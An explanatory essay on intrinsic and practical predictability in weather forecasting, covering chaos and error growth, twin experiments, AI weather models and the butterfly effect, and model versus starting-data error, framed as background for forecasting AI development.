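# Intrinsic and practical predictability in forecasts of AI development

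## What are intrinsic and practical predictability?

Predictability is the extent to which someone can work out a system's future from its present state. Meteorologists have studied it since the early computer forecasts of the 1950s to understand why weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. Part of the reason is that measurements are patchy and models are flawed, and improving them lets meteorologists forecast further ahead. But the nature of the atmosphere may also limit how far ahead they can forecast, however good the measurements and models become. Practical predictability is how far ahead meteorologists can forecast with the tools they have, and intrinsic predictability is how far ahead they could forecast with nearly perfect ones.

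Forecasts of AI development, such as estimates of the year AI systems will do some kind of work unaided, also go wrong, and forecasters face the same question about why. The terms "intrinsic predictability" and "practical predictability" come from weather research.

### State, parameters and structure

A system's state is the set of numbers that describes it completely at one moment. Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, gives the pendulum as the simplest case. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle and the speed at which the angle changes. The state of a working weather model contained more than ten million numbers when Smith wrote. A system's dynamics are the rules that determine how its state changes over time. If those rules involve no randomness, any one state determines all later ones.

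A model stands in for those rules. In *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) write a model as a function of starting values, outside influences and parameters, which are the fixed numbers inside the rules, such as a growth rate. The model's structure is the set of variables in the function and how they affect each other.

A famous small model has all of these parts in plain view. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was interested in flows that obey fixed rules and yet never repeat themselves. The simplest example he knew of came from simplifying another researcher's equations for a layer of fluid that turns over because something heats it from below. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, used three equations:

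dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = −XZ + rX − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

Here X is the strength of the overturning motion, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z the distortion of the temperature profile from bottom to top. The run started from X = 0, Y = 1, Z = 0, with parameters σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, where r measures how hard the fluid is driven. A steady circulation survives small disturbances when r is below about 24.74, but at 28 it does not, and the motion continues indefinitely without repeating. An error of a few units in r can therefore change the kind of behaviour the model produces, as well as the numerical values.

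The model's structure is also flawed. Lorenz derived the three equations by keeping three terms of an infinite series and dropping the rest, which no choice of σ, b and r can restore. He warned that the result could not be expected to resemble strong convection.

A forecast can fail because its starting values are wrong (initial-condition error), its parameters are wrong (parameter error), or its model has the wrong structure (structural model error, which Smith calls "model inadequacy"). It can also fail because outside influences differ from what the forecaster assumed (scenario uncertainty). These sources can't always be cleanly separated. Smith points out that if the model's structure is wrong, it is unclear what the "correct" starting values or the "true" parameters would even be.

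### The two definitions

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard wording, taken from a 2017 paper by Ying and Zhang. Intrinsic predictability is "the ability to predict given nearly perfect representation of the dynamical system" and nearly perfect initial and boundary conditions. (Boundary conditions are the values a model needs at the edges of the region it covers.) Practical predictability is how well forecasters can predict when there are "realistic uncertainties in both the forecast model" and the initial and boundary conditions.

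The definition of practical predictability covers errors in the forecast model as well as errors in measurement. A forecaster whose predictions become useless after ten days has found a practical limit, but doesn't yet know whether the data or the model caused it.

Practical limits change as forecasting improves. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best global weather model gave useful forecasts about seven days ahead in the late 1980s and about ten days ahead three decades later. The intrinsic limit, which most estimates put at around two weeks, should stay the same whatever forecasters do.

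Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier works for this division. The underlying idea comes from Lorenz (1996). *Predictability – a problem partly solved* defines error as the difference between a system's assumed or predicted state and its actual state, and treats the rate at which error grows as the key to how predictable the system is. Lorenz had already made a similar distinction in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), where the instability of the atmosphere sets an upper bound on predictability and the skill of existing forecasts sets a lower one. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, counts that study among the first to examine practical predictability in a working global forecast system.

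*Practical and intrinsic predictability of severe and convective weather at the mesoscales* (Melhauser and Zhang, 2012) applied the two ideas to a single storm, a line of violent thunderstorms that crossed the United States on 9–10 June 2003. Melhauser and Zhang first simulated it with an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose starting states differed by about as much as real measurement errors. Most runs produced broad areas of severe storms, but they varied widely in how well they matched the event, which showed the practical limit. Melhauser and Zhang then cut the starting differences to nearly a tenth of typical errors. They concluded that better starting data might have improved the forecast, but that the real storm could have been close to a tipping point between developing and not developing, where predictability would be intrinsically limited.

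Both of these experiments took place inside a model, as attempts to find an intrinsic limit usually do, because nobody has a second atmosphere to start from an almost identical state. The quality of the estimate therefore depends on the quality of the model. Smith (2006) argues in *Predictability past predictability present* that predictability takes form only within our models, so better models may later overturn a limit that looks theoretical today.

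### When errors double at a fixed rate

Chaos is the usual reason for thinking that an intrinsic limit exists. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially on average. Lorenz illustrated this in 1963 with a simplified rule for successive peaks of Z, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The next peak is twice the current one if the current one is below one half, and 2 minus twice the current one if it is above.

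If this rule starts from 0.300 and again from 0.301, the values are 0.600 and 0.602 after one step, and 0.800 and 0.796 after two. The gap doubles at each step, from 0.001 to 0.002 to 0.004, and by the seventh step it is 0.128, large enough to spoil most forecasts. Measuring the starting value twice as precisely halves the initial gap, as between 0.3000 and 0.3005, and the gap then reaches 0.128 at the eighth step. Halving the error adds exactly one step before the gap gets that large, and halving it again would add another.

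In general, suppose an error starts at size E₀, doubles every D days, and becomes intolerable at size E\*. The forecast then lasts for

D × log₂(E\*/E₀) days.

Each halving of E₀ extends the forecast by D days. With a three-day doubling time, thirty extra days would take ten halvings, or measurements about a thousand times better. But anyone who could keep improving the measurements could keep extending the forecast without limit.

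Real chaotic systems are less regular than this. Smith stresses that the exponential growth is only an average. An error that stays the same size at half the steps and quadruples at the other half has the same average growth as one that doubles at every step. In parts of the 1963 model, every error shrinks for a while. Errors also stop growing once two forecasts differ as much as two states picked at random. And the model does not determine how long the limit is for the real atmosphere. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (Shen et al., 2023) quotes Lorenz recalling in 2007 that it "didn't tell you whether they were a week or year or what".

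If errors double at a fixed rate, the definition of intrinsic predictability as the forecast range from "nearly perfect" starting data gives no single answer, because data closer to perfect always give a longer forecast. Zhang and colleagues describe the intrinsic limit as one that nobody can extend by any means. Such a limit is possible only if errors grow in a different way.

### When smaller errors double faster

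In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, published six years later, Lorenz (1969) considered fluids in which large swirls contain smaller ones, which contain smaller ones still. He argued that in some of these fluids, two almost identical states will, within a finite time, differ as much as two states chosen at random, and that making the initial difference smaller does not lengthen that time.

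Errors in the position of a cyclone double in about three days, but Lorenz explained in 1982 why halving today's observational errors would not add three days to the forecast. Models with a three-day doubling time leave out thunderstorms, squall lines and dust whirls, whose errors double in hours or minutes and spread to larger weather systems. He estimated in 1969 that even perfect observation of the large scales would help for only a day or so. After that, errors from smaller scales would have made the large-scale picture about as wrong as ordinary measurements make it now.

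Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, turns this into a sum. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that a model forecasts well for seven days, that its observations are perfect, and that its owners buy a computer able to halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors now sit at a smaller scale. If errors there double twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven, then an eighth. The total is

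7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 7 × 2 = 14 days,

and no computer gets past it.

The table sets this beside a fixed doubling time of three days, with both forecasts starting from a seven-day range.

| Number of halvings | Range in days if starting error halves and doubling time stays at three days | Range in days if box width halves and each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.5 |
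| 2 | 13 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 16 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 19 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 37 | 13.99 |

After one halving the two columns are almost the same, so a forecaster who had made a single improvement, and gained about three days from it, could not tell which column applied. The forecaster would need several rounds of improvement to see whether the gains held steady or shrank.

The factor of one half is Palmer's example, and the ceiling is sensitive to it. If each gain is a fraction q of the one before, the ceiling is the original range divided by 1 − q. When q is 0.8, an original range of seven days gives a ceiling of 35 days. When q is 1, the gains never shrink, so there is no ceiling, as in the fixed-rate case.

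In a fluid, q depends on how energy is shared among swirls of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues summarise Lorenz's result: if energy falls off slowly enough towards the small scales, errors double faster there and the range of prediction is finite, whereas a steeper fall might allow unlimited prediction. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) argues that Lorenz's image of a butterfly setting off a tornado referred to this finite limit, not to ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008) reports that his theory is widely accepted but his model much less so, mainly because he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy pattern that did not seem to belong with them.

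### What it takes to state a forecast limit

So far "seven days" has meant the point at which a forecast stops being good, without a definition of "good". Wesselkamp and colleagues list three things a forecaster must supply before such a number is meaningful: something to check the forecast against, normally observations; a score, which is a rule for expressing the mismatch as a number; and a tolerance, which is the score beyond which the forecast is no longer acceptable. The forecast limit is the first time the score reaches the tolerance.

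The tolerance can be a fixed amount. Shen and colleagues quote an illustration from Lorenz in which a temperature error of 1 °C doubles every four days. With the same model and data, the forecast limit is eight days for someone who can accept an error of 4 °C and four days for a farmer who needs to be within 2 °C.

More often the tolerance comes from a reference forecast, a simple alternative that the real forecast ought to beat. For weather the usual reference is climatology, the long-run average for the time of year, and the limit is the point at which the weather model does no better than that average. The ten-day figure for today's weather forecasts uses a fixed tolerance instead. Forecasters correlate predicted and observed departures from normal in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which has roughly half the atmosphere's mass below it, and call the forecast skilful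 while the correlation stays above 60%.

How a forecast is scored also matters. Smith ran 512 nearly identical starting states through the 1963 model and found that they eventually split into two groups, one with X well above zero and the other with X well below it. The forecast with the smallest average squared error was then close to zero, a value X could not take at that point. The split forecast scores poorly on this measure, even though it gives information about where the system can be.

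To apply these ideas to AI, a forecaster has to define the state of AI development and choose the score, reference forecast and tolerance that determine when a forecast fails. It is unclear whether successive improvements in data and models would each extend how far ahead such forecasts work by the same amount, or by less each time. It is also unclear whether the errors so far come mostly from not knowing where AI stands today or from having the wrong model of how it advances.

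## How is the intrinsic limit of weather forecasts estimated, and how firm is it?

Meteorologists estimate the intrinsic limit mainly with identical-twin experiments. They run one weather model twice from almost the same starting state, treating one run as the real atmosphere and the other as a forecast, and measure how quickly the two diverge. Because both runs use the same equations, the forecast has no model error, and every difference between the runs grows from the small difference at the start. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection Permitting Model Simulations*, deliberately excluded model error for this reason.

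The gap between the runs stops growing, or saturates, once they are no more alike than two weather states picked at random. The time this takes is the estimated limit.

### The experiment by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues used the working forecast model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with a 9-km grid and more than 900 million grid points. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six start dates, 24–26 December 2015 and 24–26 June 2016. The ten starting states for each date differed by about as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the weather at that moment.

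Zhang and colleagues then shrank those differences to one tenth and ran everything again. Reducing the error in wind speed to a tenth reduces the error in energy to a hundredth, so they regarded these starting states as nearly perfect. They left out the random variations in the model's physics that ECMWF's everyday ensembles also use, to represent model error.

To see whether the answer depended on the model, they ran a pair of forecasts with an American model, whose 3-km grid is fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly. The model needed so much computing that they could run only one pair, for ten days.

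The European runs had spread out fully after 10 to 12 days with starting errors of today's size, and after 14 to 15 days with errors a tenth as large. The 60% correlation threshold gave similar limits of about ten days for the full-size errors and 13 to 15 for the reduced ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore put the practical limit at about ten days and estimated that cutting starting errors tenfold could add up to five more. The reduced errors took three to four days to grow to today's size, after which the forecasts deteriorated much as ordinary ones do. They also estimated that a 20% cut in starting error would add one day and a 50% cut would add two.

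The 15-day forecast from 24 December 2015 illustrates the loss of predictability. It missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe. A second run, which started with one of the tenth-size differences, predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where the real weather was normal or mild. The two forecasts differed from each other about as much as the original differed from the real weather.

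The two-week figure applies to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. In the same runs, errors saturated in under three days for features smaller than 200 km, under five days for those smaller than 400 km, and under ten days for those smaller than 1,000 km.

Errors in the American pair grew at a rate within the range of the European runs, so the result is less likely to be specific to one model. But a single ten-day pair can't show whether errors saturate on day 15.

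### Why the gains run out

Zhang and colleagues fitted a short equation to the growth of the differences between runs:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the difference as a share of its maximum, and a is the rate at which existing large-scale errors multiply. The term b is the slow rate at which new error spreads up from small scales, such as those of rain clouds, even when ε is zero. The last bracket slows the growth as ε approaches its maximum.

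The table illustrates the effect of b by giving the number of days until ε reaches one half. It uses round values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.001 per day, rather than the fitted ones. Each step from 1% down to 0.0001% cuts the wind error by a factor of ten.

| Starting error energy, as a share of its maximum | Days if b = 0.001 | Days if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.01% | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| 0.0001% | 12.4 | 27.6 |
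| 0 | 12.4 | No limit |

Without b, every tenfold cut in the initial error adds nine days to the forecast range. With b, the first tenfold cut adds three and a half days and the next adds about two hours. Zhang and colleagues also concluded from their fitted values that reducing the error below one tenth of its current level might gain only hours or minutes.

But they had run only two sizes of starting error, so the levelling-off below one tenth came from the fitted curve. Bo-Wen Shen, a mathematician at San Diego State University, objected to relying on the curve. In the published review of Shen and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, Shen argued that a and b are adjustable numbers with no physical interpretation.

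An earlier experiment tested smaller errors directly. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability*, used the German weather model ICON with a 40-km grid. They chose 12 start dates spread over a year, ran five forecasts from each, and set the starting differences at 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of today's uncertainty. Cutting the uncertainty by about 90% extended predictability by four to five days, and cutting it further to 0.1% added little. The levelling-off therefore appears in model runs as well as in the fitted curve.

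Selz and colleagues also found that the cause of error growth depends on the size of the starting errors. Errors of today's size grow exponentially, mostly within large weather systems. Once the starting errors are small enough, they grow faster than exponentially, and most of the growth begins in the moist rising air of clouds and spreads to larger scales. In their 2022 conference abstract, Selz and colleagues report that this spread from clouds is unimportant on average at today's level of starting error. Because this spread sets the intrinsic limit, meteorologists could not have measured the limit by watching how today's average forecast goes wrong.

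The abstract also mentions a weakness, which is that a 40-km grid can't represent individual storm clouds, so the model needs an approximate rule for their effects. When Selz and colleagues replaced a rule that included randomness with one that did not, predictability lasted 5–10% longer, or roughly a day over two weeks, but only for small starting errors.

The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh objected that Zhang and colleagues had neglected how model error affects the growth of uncertainty. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that estimating the intrinsic limit requires assuming a perfect model. They added that better starting data alone would "surely not achieve" the five-day gain, because the forecast model would also have to improve.

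### Where the two-week figure came from

The two-week figure is much older than these experiments. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* traces it to a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney, which reported in 1966 on whether a worldwide observing programme was feasible. Meteorologists often credit the figure to Lorenz's 1969 work. Lorenz later recalled that the observing programme needed a great deal of money and therefore "selling points".

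Three global models were available at the time. Errors did not grow at all in Leith's model, doubled in ten days in Smagorinsky's, and doubled in five days in Mintz's. The committee adopted the five-day doubling time, which made one-week forecasts look promising, two-week forecasts borderline, and one-month forecasts hopeless.

At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in 14 days. By 1970, models gave a doubling time of about three days, which means an error grows sevenfold in just over eight days. People still used the two-week figure, and later researchers supported it with different arguments.

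Shen and his co-authors go further and deny that Lorenz's 1969 model can establish any limit, pointing out that it lacks friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms in the middle latitudes. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* also disputes the mathematics. The 1969 argument adds up the time that errors take to climb from each scale of motion to the next, and the paper argues that whether the total is finite depends on how one divides the scales. A referee replied that the scales have to shrink by a constant ratio rather than in equal steps, because small swirls turn over faster than large ones. The editor, Olivier Talagrand, saw no mathematical flaw in the paper but thought much of the derivation unnecessary, and pointed out that Zhang and colleagues had also arrived at a limit of two or three weeks.

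The account of 1966 draws on Lorenz's own writings and is convincing. It undermines the usual attribution to Lorenz but doesn't affect the estimates from the twin experiments, which don't depend on his 1969 formula.

### Skilful runs past two weeks

Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge the limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They looked for starting states from which GraphCast would follow the real weather for much longer than two weeks. GraphCast is a neural network that learned to forecast from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather.

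With a neural network, researchers can calculate how a change in any starting value would alter the error days later. Vonich and Hakim began with the ERA5 state, ran a forecast, compared it with what happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones, up to 14 days. They did this for 732 start times, two for every day of 2020.

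At ten days, forecasts from the adjusted states had an average squared error 86% lower than forecasts from the unadjusted states, and the reduction was always at least 77%. For 61 of the start times, the procedure was extended to 32 days using more precise arithmetic. The correlation between these forecasts and the real weather stayed above 60% for 27.5 days, and some skill was statistically detectable for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

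Vonich and Hakim argue that these forecasts should be impossible if small-scale errors ruin every forecast within two weeks. They suggest that such errors may affect large weather systems only weakly.

But Vonich and Hakim tuned GraphCast's two starting states, which contain roughly ten million numbers on a one-degree grid, to match weather that had already happened. This gave them less freedom to fit the outcome than ten million numbers suggests, because in the 32-day runs the starting values amounted to only 1.6% of the values to be matched. As they acknowledge, their result shows that good starting states exist in GraphCast, but not how to find one in time to make a forecast.

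Vonich and Hakim also measured a different quantity from twin experiments, which measure how long a run from a typical nearby starting state stays close to the original run. Their limit is the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. Someone who knows the outcome can pick the rare starting state whose run happens to stay close to it, so their 27.5 days and the two weeks from twin experiments could both be correct.

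GraphCast's grid in this study is also too coarse to represent thunderstorms, so the model cannot simulate errors that begin in one and spread. Vonich and Hakim therefore limit their claim to large weather systems.

The best test of the adjusted states was to try them in a different model. If the adjustments had only corrected errors in ERA5, they should have helped any good model about equally. In Pangu-Weather, another AI weather model, the largest reduction in average error was 21%, four days ahead, compared with 62% in GraphCast at the same range. Some of the adjustments must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's faults. An earlier study by Vonich and Hakim of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, which suggested that model error hardly mattered, but the larger sample contradicted this.

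The comparison slightly disadvantages Pangu-Weather, which has no inputs for vertical air motion or precipitation and takes only one starting state, while GraphCast takes two. The 21% and 62% figures therefore don't cleanly separate errors in the data from errors in the model, and Vonich and Hakim leave the exact split to future work.

### AI weather models and the butterfly effect

In Vonich and Hakim's twin experiment with GraphCast, small differences between the runs shrank at first and then doubled about once a day. GraphCast did not produce the rapid early growth seen in physics-based models. Meteorologists call that growth, and its spread to larger scales, the butterfly effect, and it is why twin experiments with physics-based models find a limit to predictability.

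In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) looked for the butterfly effect in six AI models. They started each model from states that differed by one thousandth of today's uncertainty and compared the results with those of ICON, a physics-based model. In ICON, run on a 2.5-km grid, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. The AI models Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such rapid growth. Each further cut in their starting error extended the forecast by the same amount, so these models have no intrinsic limit.

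GraphCast (in a finer version than Vonich and Hakim used) and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, did appear to have limits of about 15 and 17 days. But the early error growth in both models came from rounding errors on graphics processors, the chips that usually run such models, and not from rain. When Selz and Craig ran NeuralGCM on an ordinary processor, its limit disappeared.

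Newer AI models generate ensembles by adding randomness inside the network. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four of them in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* and concluded that these models too have difficulty reproducing the fast growth of small-scale differences between forecasts. The evidence is strongest for the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, in which differences at scales of around 400 km began more than ten times too small and remained too small. In the other three, differences at that scale were already at their maximum when the forecasts began, so they could not grow.

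Vonich and Hakim suggest that the AI models may be right and that large-scale motion may govern most of the atmosphere's predictability. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose instead that the networks learn from data that leave out small and fast motions, so they learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems but not the rapid error growth.

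They tested this on a small artificial system that Lorenz devised later, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Its equations are known, and it has a butterfly effect. Networks trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast those variables well but missed the butterfly effect, with errors that grew about eight times too slowly. Networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

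Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. It comes in four versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that as the step shortened from 24 hours to 1, small errors grew much faster and the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. They don't claim that the one-hour version has the true butterfly effect, partly because it generates too much variation at the smallest scales.

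The artificial system certainly has the butterfly effect, yet networks that forecast the system well did not reproduce the effect. Its absence from AI weather models is therefore poor evidence that the atmosphere lacks it. Even a model that forecasts well can give a poor estimate of how far ahead forecasting is possible.

### Every estimate depends on a model

Lorenz pointed out that an estimate of this kind is only as accurate as the model that produces it. Toth, Feng and Pena (2017), in *Predictability Revisited*, say that imperfect models apparently can't directly show how well a perfect one would forecast. The obvious alternative, finding two nearly identical days in past weather and tracking how the weather diverged afterwards, is limited by short records. Even the closest matches differ by far more than the errors in the data that start today's forecasts.

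Estimates vary widely between models. The table's figures for the last two models come from a 2021 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, which *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* summarises.

| Model | Estimated limit | What counts as the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, 9-km grid (Zhang and colleagues) | 14–15 days | Differences stop growing |
| ICON, 20- to 80-km grids (Selz and Craig) | 12–13 days | Differences reach a quarter of their maximum energy |
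| GraphCast on graphics processors (Selz and Craig) | About 15 days, from rounding errors | Differences reach a quarter of their maximum energy |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora (Selz and Craig) | None found | Differences reach a quarter of their maximum energy |
| Full atmospheric model (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 20–25 days | Differences stop growing |
| The same study's model with simplified physics | 65–70 days | Differences stop growing |

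Some of this spread comes from the choice of threshold, but that choice can't explain why one model has a limit and another has none, or why simplifying the physics roughly triples the time. GraphCast's 15 days matches the physics-based figure for the wrong reason, so matching estimates are weak support unless errors also grow in the same way in both models.

Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are more reliable on this question. Their physics-based simulations gave a consistent picture at every grid size, with errors starting in rain and spreading outwards. The best-supported estimate of the limit for large weather systems in the middle latitudes is roughly two to three weeks, though this is not a measured property of the atmosphere. The treatment of clouds is the most doubtful part of the estimate. Sun and colleagues accept that the figure could change when global models have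 grids finer than about 1 km and can fully represent the rising air inside storms. Zhang and colleagues expect errors to grow faster in finer models, at least at small scales, which would shorten the limit. They also allow that adding the missing scales could lengthen it, a possibility Lorenz raised in 1982.

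## Do weather forecasts fail more from wrong starting data or from wrong models?

Twin experiments leave out model error by design, but real forecasts contain errors from both the starting data and the model. Weather services want to know which source does more damage, because it affects whether they should spend on observations or on the model. Meteorologists usually count parameter error and structural model error together as "model error".

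Since Lorenz's work on chaos, much of the research on forecast failure has focused on starting data. In *Model error in weather forecasting* (2001), Orrell, Smith and colleagues argued that this interest in chaos had obscured the role of the model. They found that the model was a major source of error in the first three days of ECMWF's forecasts.

### How far a model drifts

An error in the starting state takes time to grow and may even shrink at first, whereas a wrong model produces errors immediately, even from a perfect starting state, because it changes the state at the wrong rate. Orrell and colleagues used this difference to measure model error separately from starting-state error.

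They call the rate at which a state changes its tendency. The tendency error is the model's rate of change minus the real one, both taken at the state the atmosphere is actually in:

tendency error = G(x) − dx/dt

Here x is the real state, expressed in the model's variables, and G(x) is the model's rate of change for that state. A perfect model has a tendency error of zero.

Drift is the tendency error added up over time. To calculate it, Orrell and colleagues started a forecast from the observed weather, recorded its error a few hours later, then started again from the observed weather. They added these errors together with their directions, so opposite errors cancel. Because each forecast is short, errors in the starting state have little time to grow.

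A model run shadows reality if it stays within a chosen distance of what happened. A well-chosen starting error can offset only part of the drift. Suppose that drift pushes a run 10 units in one direction and that starting errors keep their size. A run that starts in exactly the right place ends 10 units away, while one that starts 5 units away on the opposite side ends 5 units away. No other starting point keeps the run closer throughout. Orrell and colleagues derived a general law that, on average, a model can shadow reality no more closely than about half the drift.

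The law is approximate. It assumes that drift is unrelated to the directions in which errors grow or shrink, and it works best when model error is large. Orrell and colleagues tested it on small artificial systems, using models with 8 variables to follow a system with 40, and it held to within 5%.

Orrell and colleagues studied a simpler example, Lorenz's three-equation model. They treated a version with the parameter r set to 28.0 as reality and forecast it using a version with r = 28.1. They started 500 forecasts within 0.01 of the true state. Some were still that close after 0.04 units of model time, but none were after 0.08 units. When the forecasting model had the correct r, some forecasts stayed within 0.01.

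Because r appears only in the term rX, the tendency error is 0.1 × X. If X is 4, the drift reaches about 0.016 at time 0.04 and 0.032 at time 0.08. Half the drift is then 0.008 at the earlier time, which is within the 0.01 limit, and 0.016 at the later time, which exceeds it. An error of less than half a percent in one parameter moves all 500 forecasts away from reality together, and the spread between them does not reveal the error because they all share it.

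### Drift in ECMWF's forecasts

For real forecasts, Orrell and colleagues treated ECMWF's own estimate of the weather as the truth. They combined errors in wind and temperature at all heights north of 30°N into a single measure called total energy. On this scale, the starting states in ECMWF's ensemble typically differed from the central one by about 45 units.

The average drift was 138 units after six hours and 315 after a day. Drifts on successive days pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the total grew roughly as the square root of time. The formula that Orrell and colleagues fitted gives about 463 units after two days and 574 after three, so each day adds less than the day before. If the error grew exponentially from wrong starting data, each day would add more. The average error of five real forecasts from October 1999 to February 2000 followed the drift curve closely for about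 three days.

The law also gives an estimate of about four hours for how long the model could shadow the weather to within 45 units. The drift grows at a rate of 138 units in six hours, so half the drift reaches 45 units in about four hours. No small change to the starting state is expected to keep the forecast that close for longer.

After three days, the real error rose above the drift curve. Orrell and colleagues explained the difference by supposing that the errors a model makes in its first hours then grow exponentially, as errors in the starting data do. They estimated that this secondary growth roughly equals the drift after five days. They attribute it to the model, although by then it behaves like error in the starting data.

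Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, argued against two other explanations of the flattening curve. The first is that small-scale errors grow quickly and stop, leaving slower large-scale errors to take over. Orrell argued that this process would match a square root only by coincidence. It should also make the drift depend on whether one adds up 6-hour or 24-hour errors, but the two gave similar results. The second explanation is that ECMWF's estimate of the weather was wrong. Orrell tripled the measurement noise in a small artificial system, and the drift changed little.

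These are good replies, but the evidence comes from a few months of forecasts by a model that ECMWF has since replaced. If models have improved faster than starting data, each one's share of forecast error may have changed.

### The case for starting data

*Initial-Value vs. Model-Induced Forecast Error* (Jankov, Toth and Feng, 2022) attributes most forecast error outside the tropics to starting data. The researchers studied an American ensemble whose members all used the same model, so differences between members came only from their starting states. After removing features too small to predict, they divided the remaining differences into errors of position, such as a storm in the wrong place, and errors of structure, such as a storm of the wrong strength.

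Differences in structure made up only about 1% of the variation between ensemble members from the fifth day on, but about 10% of the ensemble's error against the real weather up to ten days ahead. Jankov and colleagues concluded that starting errors mostly put weather systems in the wrong place, and that the 10% came from the model.

This estimate assumes that model error shows up as errors in structure. A model that moves every storm too fast puts storms in the wrong place, and the method would count that error as coming from the starting data. Jankov and colleagues acknowledge that models make systematic errors in the speed of atmospheric waves, so 10% could be too low.

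A more direct test is to start one centre's model from another centre's data. *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (Magnusson, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared four sets of forecasts, made every fifth day for a year. For two of the sets, ECMWF and the American weather service each ran their own model from their own data. The other two sets came from an American research laboratory's model, started from ECMWF's data for one set and the American weather service's data for the other. Magnusson and colleagues checked all four sets against the British weather service's estimate of the weather, to avoid favouring either centre.

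In forecasts five to seven days ahead, ECMWF's model and the laboratory's model had similar errors over each hemisphere when both started from ECMWF's data, and both did significantly better than the forecasts that started from American data. For at least eight days, the choice of starting data affected typical errors in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface more than the choice of model did.

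Errors in the starting data were also the main cause of one unusually bad forecast. On 7 March 2016, ECMWF badly misjudged the weather over northern Europe six days ahead. The laboratory's model produced a similar error from ECMWF's starting data and a much smaller one from the American data. On average, though, ECMWF's data were better.

The experiment compares models with each other, so it can't detect a fault they all share. Orrell and colleagues had raised the same objection to earlier swaps of this kind. Magnusson and colleagues point out that the result means only that these models were of similar quality, not that the model is unimportant. The starting data also depend partly on the model, because each centre produces them by correcting a short forecast with new observations. Some of the advantage of ECMWF's data may therefore come from its model.

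The history of forecasting gives less support to the case for starting data. Zhang and colleagues say that forecasters have greatly reduced errors, particularly in starting data, and could reduce them further, but they did not measure how much of today's error comes from each source. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, examined 30 years of ECMWF's progress and concluded that model improvements had contributed most, with a large contribution from better starting data around the year 2000. Magnusson and colleagues describe the full version of that study as finding similar contributions from models and starting data. Neither account makes starting data the main cause of the improvement, and even if it were, the source of error that forecasters have reduced most need not be the largest one left.

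### The choice of what to measure

Jankov et al. and Magnusson et al. mainly measured the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, while Orrell et al. measured total energy. When Orrell et al. repeated their analysis with the 500-hectopascal height, model error usually dominated for only a day or so, compared with three days for total energy.

Orrell argued in 2002 that model error can't stay large in one measure and small in the other, because errors in wind and temperature eventually affect the 500-hectopascal height. He tested this on an artificial system with 8 large, slow variables and 32 small, fast ones, in which most of the model error affected the small variables. Errors in the large variables doubled in just under two days because errors in the small variables spread into them. When Orrell disturbed only the large variables, the error in them hardly grew. Someone who looked only at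 the large variables might have blamed the rapid growth on chaos.

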